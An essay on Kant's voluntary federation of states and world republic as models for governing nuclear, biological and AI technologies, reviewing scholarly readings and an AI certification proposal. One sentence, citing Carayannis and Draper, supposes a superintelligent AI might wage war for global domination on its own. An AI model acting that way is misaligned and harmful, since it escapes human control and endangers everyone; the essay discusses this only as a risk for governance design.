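# A Kantian federation of states as a model for governing powerful technologies, and the objection that pessimism fulfils itself

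## What Kant proposed and what controlling a technology requires

A Kantian federation is a league of sovereign states that promise to keep the peace with one another while each continues to make its own laws. The Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) gave the idea its best-known form in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), a short essay written as a treaty, with preliminary articles, definitive articles and supplements. Luigi Caranti, in *The Kantian Federation*, counts the League of Nations and the United Nations among the institutions inspired by Kant's proposal.

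Kant was writing about war, but powerful technologies now also raise the question of how far states must bind themselves for their common safety. A technology is powerful in this sense if its misuse or failure in one country could do catastrophic harm in others. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the usual examples. Whether a union on Kant's pattern could control them depends on what that pattern is, and readers have disagreed about that since his essay appeared. It also depends on what control would require, and Kant offers almost nothing on that subject.

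### Why peaceful neighbours are still a threat

Kant starts from the state of nature between states, in which no common law or court settles disputes, so each state judges its own case. He considers this a state of war even when nobody is fighting, because he defines war to include the constant threat of hostilities.

Kant gives his reasoning in a footnote. Two people who live under one government give each other security, because the authorities have power over both. Without that government they lose this security, whatever they intend. Kant argues that each then harms the other merely by living next to him in a lawless condition, even if he does nothing. Each may therefore demand that the other either enter a common legal order or move out of reach. States cannot move, so they are left with the common legal order. As Kant remarks later in the essay, human beings live on the surface of a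 sphere and must in the end put up with one another as neighbours.

Pauline Kleingeld (2006), in *Kant's Theory of Peace*, stresses that Kant's argument requires only that free agents can violate one another's freedom, not that they actually do. That possibility is enough to require laws and someone to enforce them, although Kant also believed people were prone to violence. If she is right, even a state with the friendliest government remains a threat in Kant's sense until something other than its own goodwill backs its promises. A peace treaty does not remove this threat either, since it ends one war but leaves both parties free to find a pretext for the next.

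Two years later, in the first part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), which W. Hastie translated as *The Science of Right*, Kant wrote that in the state of nature a state may act first against a neighbour that is arming. It may even treat the formidable growth of a neighbour's power as an injury before that neighbour has done anything, and he calls an attack on this ground "warrantable". But he holds that the condition which permits such attacks is itself wrong in the highest degree and that neighbouring states have a duty to leave it, so he is not recommending preventive war. Kant was thinking of power gained by acquiring territory, but his reasoning applies with little change to a decisive new weapon. A state that acquires one may alarm others into considering a first strike even if it has no hostile plan.

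### The three definitive articles

The essay's main proposals rest on a single postulate, that all who can affect one another must belong to some civil constitution. Kant writes one definitive article for each of the three relations in which he sees people affecting one another: citizens with their own state, states with each other, and states with foreigners.

The first requires every state to have a republican constitution. A republic in Kant's sense is a state of free and equal citizens under one common legislation, with representatives and an executive separate from the legislature. A monarch could govern this way, but Kant classes democracy, which he understands as direct rule by everyone, as a form of despotism. He argues that republics favor peace because citizens who have to consent to a war would also have to fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt, so they will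 think hard before they agree. A ruler who owns the state gives up none of his feasts and hunts when he goes to war, so he can do it for trivial reasons.

The argument is weaker when citizens are less exposed to the burdens of war. Caranti points out that citizens who have hired professionals to do the fighting may find a war advantageous. A secret weapons programme would weaken the argument further, because citizens cannot refuse consent to something they have never heard of.

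In the second article Kant bases the law between states on a "federalism of free states". He calls this union a pacific federation and distinguishes it from a peace treaty because it aims to end all wars rather than one. It is meant to secure each member's freedom and acquires no power of its own. Its members do not have to submit to public laws or to coercion under them, as individuals must when they form a state. Kant expected the union to begin when a powerful and enlightened people formed a republic and neighbouring states joined it, and then to spread through further associations of the same sort. Kleingeld identifies that people as the French, whose revolutionary republic had made peace with Prussia in the year Kant published the essay.

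The third article limits cosmopolitan right, the law between states and foreigners, to hospitality. A stranger who arrives peacefully has a right not to be treated with hostility, but no right to stay. His hosts may turn him away if they can do so without causing his death. Kant derives this right to visit from humanity's common possession of the earth's surface, but he spends most of the discussion attacking the European trading powers, for whom visiting a country meant conquering it. He thought China and Japan wise to have restricted such guests. Kant also observes that the peoples of the earth now live in so close a community that a violation of right in one place is felt in all places. He was writing about injustice rather than contagion or fallout, but together with the postulate about people who can affect one another, his observation gives a Kantian reason to treat every state within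 reach of a technology's effects as a neighbour, however distant.

### Voluntary federation, world republic, universal monarchy

English translators of Kant use different terms for the union of states. One translation of *Perpetual Peace* has "federation of peoples" where another has "league of nations". The German does not settle the matter because Kant, as Kleingeld notes, used *Bund* both for a loose league and for a federation with coercive powers. This section therefore uses three terms with fixed meanings.

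A voluntary federation, Kant's *Völkerbund*, is a league that sovereign states can join and leave. It has common rules but cannot force members to follow them. A world republic, his *Völkerstaat*, is a state made up of states, with public laws it can enforce on its members. A universal monarchy is one power that has absorbed the other states.

The world republic and the universal monarchy are easy to confuse because both would put all humankind under one common political authority, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines world government. States would create a world republic by giving up their lawless freedom for laws that bind them all, and its citizens would remain free and equal. A universal monarchy would instead arise when one state outgrew the rest. Kant thought every ruler secretly wanted this, and he expected it to end in despotism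 and then anarchy. He preferred even the existing state of war among separate states.

The three forms also differ in how much state freedom they preserve, meaning a state's independence in making its own laws and policy, as distinct from the freedom of its citizens. A voluntary federation preserves nearly all of it. In a world republic, each member keeps only as much as the common law allows. A universal monarchy preserves none, because no separate states remain. The voluntary federation and the world republic differ in whether anyone can compel an unwilling member, not in size, since Kant imagined both growing to include every people on earth.

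### From a united power to a revocable league

Kant did not always favour the voluntary form. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) he describes a union in which even the smallest state could expect security and justice. That security would come from "a united power" acting on decisions made under common laws, rather than from the state's own strength or its own judgement of its rights. States would give up their "brutish freedom", as individuals once did, and live under a lawful constitution. Later in the essay he writes of an international government, still distant and without precedent in history, which states would be driven to accept by war, the expense of permanent armament and final exhaustion. This resembles the plan of the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French writer of the early eighteenth century, who wanted the Christian rulers of Europe to set up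 a permanent senate and a court of arbitration backed by an international army. Kleingeld accordingly reads the Kant of the 1780s as an advocate of a strong federation with coercive authority over its members.

The next stage is *On the Common Saying* (1793), the essay usually known as *Theory and Practice*. Its third part discusses relations between states in reply to the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn, who denied that humanity makes moral progress. In 1784 Kant had argued that a state could not achieve a perfect constitution until relations between states were lawful. By 1793, on Kleingeld's reading, he had reversed the order, so that states had to become republics before there could be peace between them. In 1795 he made each depend on the other. Kleingeld places Kant's move to a league without coercive powers in the 1790s but finds it most clearly in the two works that followed this essay,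 so the essay is better read as transitional than as a settled position.

In the 1795 text, Kant first describes the pacific federation, which has no public laws or coercion. Within a few paragraphs, he writes that, according to reason, states can leave their lawless condition only by accepting public binding laws, as individuals do, and forming a growing state of peoples. But states do not want this, given how they understand the law of nations. Kant concludes that the positive idea of a world republic can therefore be replaced only by its "negative surrogate", a lasting and expanding federation that averts war but is in constant danger of hostility breaking out again.

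By 1797 Kant explicitly makes the union voluntary, which is quite different from the united power he described in 1784. He lists four elements of the law of nations: states are by nature in a lawless condition; that condition is a state of war, which they have a duty to leave; they need an alliance to protect one another against outside attack, without meddling in one another's internal disputes; and this alliance must have no sovereign power. It can only be a federation that its members may revoke at any time and must renew from time to time.

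Scholars still dispute what Kant finally wanted. Most think the league was his considered goal, and a few think he favoured a federative union of states all along. Kleingeld argues that a world republic remained his ideal and that a voluntary federation is the only permissible way to reach it. Caranti holds that Kant continued to regard coercive powers as the only true guarantee of peace, but chose the league for moral reasons concerning the freedom of citizens. Kleingeld and Caranti agree that the institution Kant told states to build first is voluntary and cannot compel anyone. Caranti adds that such a league never wholly ends the state of nature between states, which is why Kant could in 1797 call perpetual peace an unachievable idea.

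### Whether the federation shares a legal constitution

Summaries of Kant often credit his federation with a shared legal constitution. The opening of the second definitive article, read alone, supports this description. Kant writes there that each state can and ought to demand that others enter with it into a constitution similar to a civil one, in which each is guaranteed its rights, and he calls the result a federation of peoples.

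Kant withdraws most of this in the following pages. He denies that the duty to leave the lawless condition applies to states as it does to individuals, because states already have an internal constitution and have outgrown the right of others to force them into a wider one. He exempts the federation's members from public law. In a footnote he proposes that nations hold a day of repentance after every war for humanity's sin in refusing to submit to a legal constitution between states. This reproach would lose much of its point if the league he had just recommended were already such a constitution.

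In §61 of the later *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant contrasts a congress of states, which its members can dissolve, with a union based on a constitution, like that of the American states. He has the congress in mind for the states of the world. "Shared legal constitution" therefore fairly describes the plan of 1784 and the world republic, but it is misleading for the voluntary federation, which has common rules but no common authority over them. The distinction matters for technology because a constitution suggests courts, inspectors and sanctions, which the league of 1795 does not include. Member states would have to add these by separate agreement, and could later withdraw from them.

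### Standing armies and wars of extermination

Kant offers no scheme for controlling technology, and none of his articles deals with inventions, laboratories or the materials of war. The idea of controlling a particular technology through political union dates from the twentieth century. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, atomic scientists lobbied for a federal world government that would have the control of atomic energy as a main function. In 1946 Albert Einstein, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wanted such a government to have sole control of offensive weapons. Kant comes closest to the subject in two of his six preliminary articles, the rules that states are to follow before the larger reforms are in place.

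Article 3 provides for the gradual abolition of standing armies. Their constant readiness threatens other states, which respond by arming, and the competition has no upper limit. The modern term "arms race", used in Jonathan Bennett's plain-English version of *Toward Perpetual Peace* (2010), fits this process. Eventually peace costs more than a short war would, and the armies themselves become a cause of offensive war because a state attacks to be rid of the expense. Kant also objects that paying men to kill and die uses them as machines, so he exempts citizens who voluntarily train from time to time to defend their country. The article therefore covers a type of force and does not restrict weapons. Its account of how armies lead to war carries over to technology. A capability that one state holds for its own safety frightens the others, and the expense of keeping up gives every state a reason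 to act early.

In article 6 Kant bans acts of war that would make trust impossible in a later peace, such as using assassins and poisoners, breaching a surrender, and inciting treason. He argues that enemies must keep some confidence in each other's way of thinking even during war, because otherwise they could not make peace and the fighting would become a war of extermination. Such a war could destroy both sides and all justice with them, and would bring perpetual peace only over "the great graveyard of humanity". Kant concludes that such a war, and the use of the means that lead to it, must be utterly forbidden.

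To some extent, that sentence prohibits nuclear or biological war, since its terms cover a weapon whose use ends in mutual extermination. But Kant expects extermination to result from the collapse of trust, not from the destructive force of any particular device. He also forbids only the use of such means, so a state could stockpile them or do the research for them without breaking article 6. Only the argument of article 3 addresses preparation, and there Kant asks for gradual abolition.

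Kant deliberately classes article 6 with the strict laws, which states must obey at once whatever the circumstances, and article 3 with those that permit delay, as long as nobody loses sight of the goal. Designers of arms agreements face the same choice between an immediate ban and a phased reduction.

### What control would require

Peace between states overlaps with control of a technology but does not guarantee it. A state at peace with all its neighbours can still let a pathogen escape from a laboratory, and the people who misuse a technology may be private citizens acting for no government. A union trying to control a powerful technology would face at least the seven tasks below. These tasks follow from the nature of the danger rather than from Kant, though his texts bear on several of them. They are the test for every proposal discussed from here on.

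1. Agree limits. The members have to settle what nobody may build, hold or do, precisely enough that they would recognise a breach when they saw one.

2. Detect breaches. This is the work of verification, the means by which states check that others are keeping an agreement. Kant's first preliminary article declares a treaty void if a party secretly reserves grounds for a future war, but he proposes no way to find the reservation. He also condemns the use of spies. A union that took him at his word on this would depend on inspection by consent.

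3. Decide disputes. Much of what a suspicious neighbour notices will be ambiguous, and while each state remains judge in its own case, an accusation is only one party's opinion. In the plan of 1784 the common laws would have settled such questions. The league of 1795 has no judge with authority over its members.

4. Respond to violators. Kant rules out punitive war between states, because punishment presupposes a superior and states have none. He does allow them to band together for protection: in article 4 he considers them justified in allying against a state whose war debts endanger the rest. Self-defence in common is therefore open to a voluntary federation, while punishment in the strict sense is not.

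5. Share benefits. A state that renounces nuclear technology, certain lines of biology or advanced AI may give up electricity, medicines or economic growth as well as a weapon, and will want something in return. The one good that Kant's federation provides is secure freedom for each member.

6. Cover every capable state. Gradual growth suits a league against war, since each new member makes some war less likely. It suits technology less well, where a single capable outsider can do the harm that all the members have renounced. Nor will every capable state be a republic, and Caranti lists it among the open questions about Kant whether states of other kinds may join at all.

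7. Keep pace with change. Limits drafted for one generation of a technology can miss the next. Here the revocable federation of 1797 has an advantage that Kant did not plan: members who must renew their union from time to time have a regular occasion to rewrite its rules. They have the same occasion to leave.

The tasks depend on one another, and several must be done quickly because of what negotiators call breakout, in which one party races to a decisive capability before the others can respond. A union with clear limits and honest inspectors can still fail to stop a breakout if the inspectors' report, the argument over what it means and the joint decision to act take longer than the breakout itself.

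## The case for a voluntary federation

Kant defends a league without power to compel by arguing that states have no right to force one another into a union, even one that reason recommends, because each is already a people living under its own laws. If he is right, a voluntary league is the proper starting point even for states strong enough to impose more. This is a better argument than saying that states will accept nothing more. That defence is weak where powerful technologies are concerned, because anyone frightened enough of engineered pathogens will keep looking for something stronger.

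### Why states may not force one another to join

Kant holds that individuals in the state of nature may force one another into a common legal order, but that states have "outgrown" such compulsion. The metaphor explains little, but Kleingeld reconstructs the argument behind it in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* by asking what each party has to lose.

People without a state have no legal order to lose. When they form a state, the strongest among them will probably dictate the terms, and the result may be despotic, but Kant thinks any legal order is better than none and that a despotism can reform itself. States, by contrast, already have laws and courts, and the better ones have a legislature through which citizens govern themselves. If states could force each other into a union, the most powerful state or alliance would write the union's laws, whether or not it was just. The union might then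 abolish rights that a weaker but better governed member had secured for its people.

This danger is real, but Kleingeld does not think it can be Kant's only reason. If only the consequences mattered, a group of decent republics could force a tyranny into their union, since its subjects would stand to gain, but Kant forbids that too. His fifth preliminary article bars any state from interfering by force in another's constitution or government, except when the other state has already split into two parts that each claim the whole, which he regards as anarchy. Kleingeld thinks the deeper reason is that a state is a union of individuals under laws they give themselves, or could come to give themselves. People who want to be rid of their ruler may still not want to join this particular union, with its own idea of justice. An outside power that decides for them acts as their guardian without their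 consent. Kleingeld mentions the failed attempts of revolutionary France, and later of the Soviet Union and the United States, to impose their own form of government on other peoples.

She contrasts this with a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Carson, who wrote in 1988 that it would be enough for all the great powers, or all the nuclear powers, to agree on a world state, since they could then compel the remaining countries to join. The plan is attractive for controlling a technology because only a few countries would have to agree, but the countries with the weapons would then impose the highest laws on the citizens of every other country.

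Kant's argument against forced membership is hardest to accept when a government has little claim to speak for its people, because it protects a tyrant's refusal to join as well as the people's right to choose. Neighbouring states also bear part of the risk when a government refuses to admit inspectors to a laboratory, so the refusal is not a purely internal matter. Two features of Kant's position soften these difficulties. States have a duty to join the league, even though nobody may force them to, so others can criticise a refusal. States may also defend themselves against an armed outsider, even though they may not force it to join.

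The league can therefore grow only by attracting members. Kleingeld describes the cycle Kant expected once a first republic had gathered some neighbours around it. War becomes so expensive that even selfish governments see an advantage in joining. Peace then frees money and attention for education and political reform, reformed states are less inclined to fight, and the league becomes more stable. The cycle does not require goodwill at the start, which is a considerable strength, but it is slow, which is a weakness when the aim is to govern powerful technologies.

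### The "negative surrogate"

Kant settles for a league as the "negative surrogate" of a world republic, which has troubled readers because he first grants that reason favours the republic. He adds that states reject in practice (*in hypothesi*) what is correct in theory (*in thesi*). Two years earlier, he had written an essay against people who make this excuse. Kevin Dodson, one of the critics whom Kleingeld answers, accuses him of giving in to the weakness he had warned others about.

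Kant calls the world republic a "positive idea" because it would establish a common legal order. The league is negative because it only averts war, and a surrogate because it does so while that legal order is missing. Kant claims that as long as states do not want a world republic, a league can hold back hostility between them and a world republic cannot. Their unwillingness matters because nobody has the right to override it. Kleingeld points out that Kant does not tell anyone to give up the idea of a world republic, or predict that states will never want one. On this reading, he is addressing the practical question of how states can begin to leave the state of nature when they do not consent to a common government.

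*International Right and Kant's World-Federation*, which defends the league as Kant's final answer, explains the unwillingness differently. It reads Kant's statement that peoples "do not at all want" a world state as a claim about the general will as reason determines it, not about the opinions governments hold. Individuals could not reasonably will to live without a state, because anarchy among them does too much harm, whereas peoples could not reasonably will a world state, because it would probably be despotic. On this reading, Kant would not be bending principle to fit the facts. But the reading is hard to reconcile with his sentence, which says that states refuse "according to their conception of the right of peoples" and that what they refuse is correct. A will determined by reason would not reject what is correct, so Kleingeld's reading fits the words better.

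### A stage on the way, or the right institution

The two interpretations also differ on the league's purpose. In Kleingeld's, the league is the first stage of a long process. Peace allows states to reform, reformed states come to agree on principles of right, and once that agreement is deep enough they may freely create a federation with laws it can enforce. That last step would still be necessary in a league of republics. Kant argues that even "good-natured and justice-loving" individuals need a state. Kleingeld attributes this need to their unnoticed prejudices and one-sided views, and she extends the argument to peoples. In his anthropology lectures, Kant allowed thousands of years for the process. Kleingeld grants that he never says how anyone would know that the time for the federation had come.

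Caranti agrees that Kant kept hoping states would one day choose to dissolve themselves into something larger. He finds it unclear how they could do so without violating the basic rights of citizens who object. He also doubts that a state can hand over its most important powers piece by piece. It can delegate many others, but it is no longer sovereign once it shares the decision to use force against outsiders. If he is right, states that join a technology treaty can delegate standards and inspection and remain fully sovereign, but they cannot do the same with the decision to fight a violator.

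Scholars also disagree about Kant's original position. Katz (2018), in *Kant's 'Bund'*, defends a voluntary reading of Kant's word for the union, against Kleingeld's view that in 1784 he meant a coercive federation. If the union was voluntary from the beginning, there is no need to explain Kant's later league as a retreat from an earlier, stronger plan.

*International Right and Kant's World-Federation* gives the league a legislature to define each state's rights and a court to apply those rules to disputes, but no executive to enforce the rulings. The article argues that such a league is worth having because, in the state of nature, two governments can each sincerely believe they are in the right, with no competent judge to decide between them. Published law ends that condition even if someone later breaks the law. The article also finds in Kant three motives that could make unenforced law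 effective. Conscientious politicians learn from it what they are required to do. Merchants want stable rules and will support the body that supplies them. Cynical politicians, who like to claim they are in the right, find it harder to twist a rule that everyone can read.

Kant's writings give more support to the court than to the legislature. In 1797 he describes a congress to which ministers bring complaints and reports of hostilities for arbitration, but his 1795 essay exempts members from public laws. The article supports the legislature by citing the phrase "supreme legislative power", which comes from a speech Kant wrote for a state that acknowledges no such power over itself and other states. He offers the free federation as a substitute for the missing legislature. A league that makes law is therefore better understood as a development of Kant's idea than as his own design.

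Friedrich Gentz raised an objection in 1800 that applies to both interpretations. He argued that states honour a free treaty only as long as none of them has both the will and the power to break it, and that in that case there would be peace without the treaty. Kleingeld replies that a standing congress changes the situation in which governments decide, because it gives them a channel of communication and a neutral forum that they would otherwise have to improvise during a crisis, or might not look for at all. She adds that sceptics count the wars that leagues failed to stop but leave out the quarrels that mediation resolved or shortened. This is a good answer for conflicts that start in suspicion or misunderstanding. For example, a league could establish whether an outbreak near a military laboratory came from weapons research or from a farm, if the host state allowed an investigation. But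 Kleingeld's reply does not meet Gentz's objection in the case of a government that has decided to build a forbidden technology and is able to do so.

The choice between the interpretations affects what a technology treaty should contain. If the league is a stage, the treaty should include a way to become stronger. It might begin with declarations and inspection by consent and add binding decisions later, each time with the approval of the peoples concerned. Kleingeld suggests a similar rule for existing world bodies, whose powers she thinks should expand only through fully democratic processes. If the league is the final form, the treaty needs only clear limits, a body that can revise them and a court that can interpret them, with any use of force left to members acting together in defence. Neither design solves breakout, because the gradual path needs time for political development that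 a fast-moving technology may not allow, and the permanent league relies on an alliance forming after the breach.

### Who may join

Kant never says outright whether a state must be a republic to enter the federation. Those who would admit only republics can point to his account of how the union begins, with a republic that is by nature inclined to peace, and to the first definitive article, which requires every state to become a republic. There are also practical reasons to limit a treaty on technology to republics. In a republic the legislature votes on the budget and can question ministers about it, and citizens can expose a secret programme with less fear of prison. This makes the state's promises easier to check, so a union of republics could manage with lighter inspection.

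Modern political science appears to strengthen this case. Kleingeld credits the political scientist Michael Doyle with showing that Kant's claim about peaceful republics holds in a narrower form, in which democracies fight other states but not one another. Doyle and later researchers developed this finding into democratic peace theory, which holds that democracies form a separate zone of peace that grows as other states become democratic. The philosopher John Rawls went further and held that if every state were a democracy, war would end for good.

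Several Kant scholars object that democratic peace theory misreads Kant. They take "free states" in the second definitive article to mean independent states, so any established sovereign state would qualify. They also see Kant's republic as a standard that real states approach by degrees, which makes a sharp line between republics and other states artificial. Kant's own example of a monarch governing in a republican spirit was Frederick II of Prussia, who at least called himself the first servant of the state. The critics' most serious complaint is that the theory concentrates on the three definitive articles and neglects the preliminary ones, including the ban on forcible interference, and so allows democracies to treat aggression against outsiders as part of the normal spread of peace.

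The critics have the stronger argument about membership. The congress that Kant described in 1797 received ministers from "courts and republics", and eighteenth-century courts belonged to kings and princes. Doyle's finding about wars between democracies may be sound whatever Kant meant, but a government that wants to keep non-republics out of a treaty cannot claim Kant's authority for it.

Whether to admit only republics becomes a pressing question when a leading developer of the technology is not one. China is a leading developer of AI, and it does not separate legislative from executive power as Kant required. A union of republics would not bind China to the limits its members accepted. The members could either keep those limits while China went ahead or abandon them to keep pace. Such a union could still usefully share safety research and coordinate exports, but it could not control the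 technology. A union open to every state capable of developing the technology would put China under the same rules as the others. But it could not rely on a free press and an independent legislature in each member state to help expose breaches, so it would depend almost entirely on verification.

For a technology that one outsider can use against everyone, it is better to open membership to any state that accepts the limits and lets others check its compliance, whatever its form of government. Republics may well be the first to sign. But a union that admitted only republics would have to expel any member that ceased to be one, just when its government had become less accountable and its laboratories more in need of inspection.

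### Two attempts to apply the idea

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers faced the membership problem in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union was a nuclear power. *The Atom Bomb and the Future of Man* (1958) weighs the danger that the bomb would destroy humanity against the danger that totalitarian rule would destroy freedom. Jaspers drew on Kant and favored an order based on agreement among free states rather than a single world state. But he did not think treaties and institutions could save anyone unless people also changed how they thought and lived.

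Jaspers puts more weight on moral conversion at the outset than Kant does. Kant thought even a people of devils could set up a good state if they had understanding, and he expected self-interest to bring governments into the league long before they deserved to join. But he agreed with Jaspers that moral conversion is needed in the end, because a peace resting only on self-interest is never secure. If Kant is right, negotiators can start with the governments they have, whereas on Jaspers's view their treaty depends most on a moral change they cannot supply.

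In *Optimising Peace Through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (2022), Elias Carayannis and John Draper invoke Kant in response to a more recent danger, the arrival of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) in a world that still treats war as normal. A state might use such a system to fight for global domination, or the system might wage that war on its own. They propose that states conclude a universal peace treaty before the technology exists.

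This is close to Kant's pact to end all wars, and it addresses a real cause of the danger, since a government that expects war has the strongest reason to hurry. But a promise of peace would only partly control the technology. It does not by itself establish which systems are too dangerous to build or provide a way to find them. It also would not stop a company in a peaceful country from building a dangerous system by mistake.

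### Certifying jurisdictions instead of firms

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, work out the institutional details that a general peace treaty leaves open. They model their scheme on the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. They did not write it as an application of Kant, but it comes close to a voluntary federation for a single technology, because states choose whether to join and no central body can punish them.

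States would first set up an International AI Organization, which would agree on minimum standards with national regulators. Trager and colleagues sketch one version, in which each country issues three kinds of licence. Developers would need a licence for any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computation. The suggested threshold is 10^24 operations, which regulators would adjust as algorithms improve. Firms that train models on a large scale would also need a licence to operate, and would have to show that their systems are secure. Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence too, and would have to account for the chips they buy, report customers who train frontier models, and refuse computing power to anyone without a licence.

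The organisation would then certify whole jurisdictions rather than companies, checking whether each country has put the standards into its law and can enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies. This division respects sovereignty and also avoids the need for international inspectors inside the leading laboratories. Such inspectors could carry away technical secrets, and a state that fears this will not let them in. Countries that cannot afford a regulator of their own could ask the organisation to monitor their firms, but would keep the power to impose penalties.

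Participating states would enforce certification through trade restrictions. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. A car maker in an uncertified country, or one that used a model trained there to design its cars, could lose those markets. States could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified jurisdictions. Aviation already works somewhat like this. The United States checks whether other countries meet international aviation standards and can bar the airlines of those that do not. China recognises foreign flight crew licences only if they meet the same standards. The ozone treaty also used trade measures against countries outside it.

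Under the final, optional element, a state would have to write the import and export restrictions into its own law to obtain its certificate. Each member of an agreement would normally like to leave enforcement to the others. This rule would make enforcement the default, and members would have to act together to avoid it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger agreement would be harder to launch, and that the departure of a few key markets could lead other members to leave in turn, returning the agreement to its weaker form or ending it.

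The scheme does well at two tasks of control, agreeing limits and keeping them current, and it gives a league a way to respond to violators without an army. It is less definite about benefits, though it would give some body the job of sharing safe AI. It has two serious gaps. First, importers would have to know which models had contributed to a product, and software is much harder to trace than timber or aircraft parts. Second, the scheme covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues leave out government-built military and intelligence systems because they expect arms control to be slower and hope that civilian rules will serve as a testing ground for it. A state seeking breakout could therefore avoid the rules by running its programme through its military.

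The proposal was for a global summit to set the milestones, with agreement on the regime's structure to follow within six months. The British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the attending states issued a declaration but did not found a certifying organisation.

### Whether entry is still voluntary

A country that declines certification under this scheme does not face military force, but it may lose its export markets and its supply of chips. Whether a country that accepts certification under this pressure consents freely depends on what Kant's argument is meant to protect.

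A federation whose members refuse certain imports easily satisfies Kant's principle of state freedom if that principle protects states only from force. Kant's rule of hospitality already lets a people turn strangers away, and a state that refuses certain imports likewise exercises its freedom to decide what may enter its territory. Kant also counted on self-interest as a reason for states to join a league.

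On Kleingeld's reading the test is stricter, because the argument protects a people's capacity to decide which laws it will live under. A small country that sells most of its output to certified markets has no real choice about meeting the standards. If it had no part in writing them, it would be living under other states' conceptions of right, which is close to what Kant said states had outgrown. Trager and colleagues address part of this problem by proposing that each government choose how to meet the standards and that the board include states without advanced AI industries. They also suggest, as one possibility, giving the most advanced states a greater say, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does on its board. That would help keep powerful states in the federation, but it would reduce the influence of the others.

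The pressure would also fall unevenly. A country with a large home market and its own chip industry could refuse and absorb the loss, while a poor country with no frontier laboratory could not. The scheme would therefore be most effective at compelling the states least able to cause the harm, while the states that matter most would remain almost free to choose.

Whether a particular version remains voluntary thus depends on its terms. A ban limited to products that carry the hazard, under standards that outsiders helped to write and with assistance for countries that want to comply, leaves a people able to refuse without unbearable hardship. A ban that spread to unrelated trade would be coercion. Trager and colleagues mention an option that comes close to this, in which states would have to accept monitoring of their firms by the organisation or by a leading power as a condition of trade.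 They expect that this would be controversial and might make certification less attractive.

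## The case for an authority that can compel states, and its cost in freedom

Trade restrictions put the most pressure on small countries that could not have built the dangerous technology anyway. A world republic would not have this weakness, since it could enforce its laws on strong and weak members alike. Kant's own premises can be used to argue for such a republic, and some of his readers think he should have accepted that conclusion. A second argument is that powerful technologies may allow one state, or even one laboratory, to harm everyone. The objection to both arguments, which Kant shared, is that an authority able to stop every defector could also oppress everyone else, and they would have no foreign country to flee to.

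### From persons to states

Kant holds that people who cannot avoid one another have a duty to submit to public laws backed by force, because nobody's rights are secure without such laws. States cannot avoid one another either, and like individuals without law, they judge their own disputes and can rely only on one another's promises. If individuals must leave the state of nature and submit to enforceable law, it is hard to see why states should be exempt.

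Laschet, in *The Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant*, asks what the analogy means for citizens. Kant held in 1797 that whatever states acquire or keep by war remains provisional until they form a universal union, like the one that turns a people into a state. A citizen's rights are then no more secure than the state that protects them, and a lost war can destroy its courts and constitution. Laschet concludes that Kant should have demanded a world republic and calls the league "inadequate and half-hearted".

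Some of Kant's sentences support him. In 1793 Kant wrote that only international right based on "enforceable public laws to which each state must submit" can counteract the threat of war. In 1797, shortly before describing the revocable league, he mentions a right of states to compel one another to abandon the state of war. That right is hard to reconcile with Kant's view that nobody may force a state into a union.

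In the world republic that Laschet has in mind, member states would keep control of all their domestic affairs and most of their foreign policy. The common authority would only protect each member's independence and territory against attack, by military means if necessary. A version for powerful technologies would also need the power to stop a short list of forbidden activities.

Besides arguing that states already have their own constitutions, Kant makes two objections in principle to an authority above them. First, he compares a state to a moral person, who is subject only to laws he gives himself, alone or with others. On this view, a state that accepted a superior would give up what makes it a state. Laschet answers that individuals keep their autonomy when they submit to a common law, so the comparison gives states no reason to refuse one. He adds that states are artificial products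 of history and cannot claim a human being's unconditional right to exist. Second, Kant argues that several nations forming one state would be a contradiction, because a law of nations presupposes separate nations. Laschet calls this circular. If the purpose of the law of nations is peace, and a single law for the whole world would achieve it better, the loss of the older law is no objection.

Laschet's first answer is good, but his doubts about the analogy also weaken his own case. If states are not persons, nobody can infer their duties directly from the duties of persons. Thomas Hobbes, who made the same comparison a century and a half before Kant, thought the state of nature less miserable for states than for individuals, because a ruler on permanent guard against his neighbours still protects his subjects' work. People in a decent state can farm, trade and go to court even while their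 government distrusts every other government, so they have less need of a higher authority than people with no government.

Mikalsen (2019) defends sovereignty without treating states as persons. He starts from each person's right not to be subject to other people's arbitrary choices. That right requires coercive public institutions, which are states, so respecting persons requires respecting state sovereignty, including self-determination and non-intervention. This is a better foundation than the analogy between states and persons, but it also limits what sovereignty can protect. If a laboratory in one country can infect people in another, those people are subject to choices their own state cannot regulate. Mikalsen's premise then supports a common authority over that laboratory, just as it supports a national authority over the roads. It does not similarly support foreign control of a state's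 schools or taxes.

### When one defector is enough

Hobbes thought that governments protected their subjects' work by standing guard against each other, but this depended on the weapons of his time. A government that can lose its cities in an afternoon no longer protects that work by standing guard, so states are much closer to the condition of individuals without a state.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this worry a general form in his vulnerable world hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states have little capacity to prevent crimes, the world has little capacity for global governance, and people's motives vary so widely that some would use a destructive power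 if they had it. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts longer than a decade. Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

In his best-known illustration, Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s, discovers a nuclear bomb anyone could make from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might ban nuclear physics or try to confiscate every battery. If they failed, bombs would destroy cities until nobody could assemble another from the ruins. In reality a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce, but nobody knew that before doing the research. Bostrom also considers technologies that only states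 can use, such as a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first.

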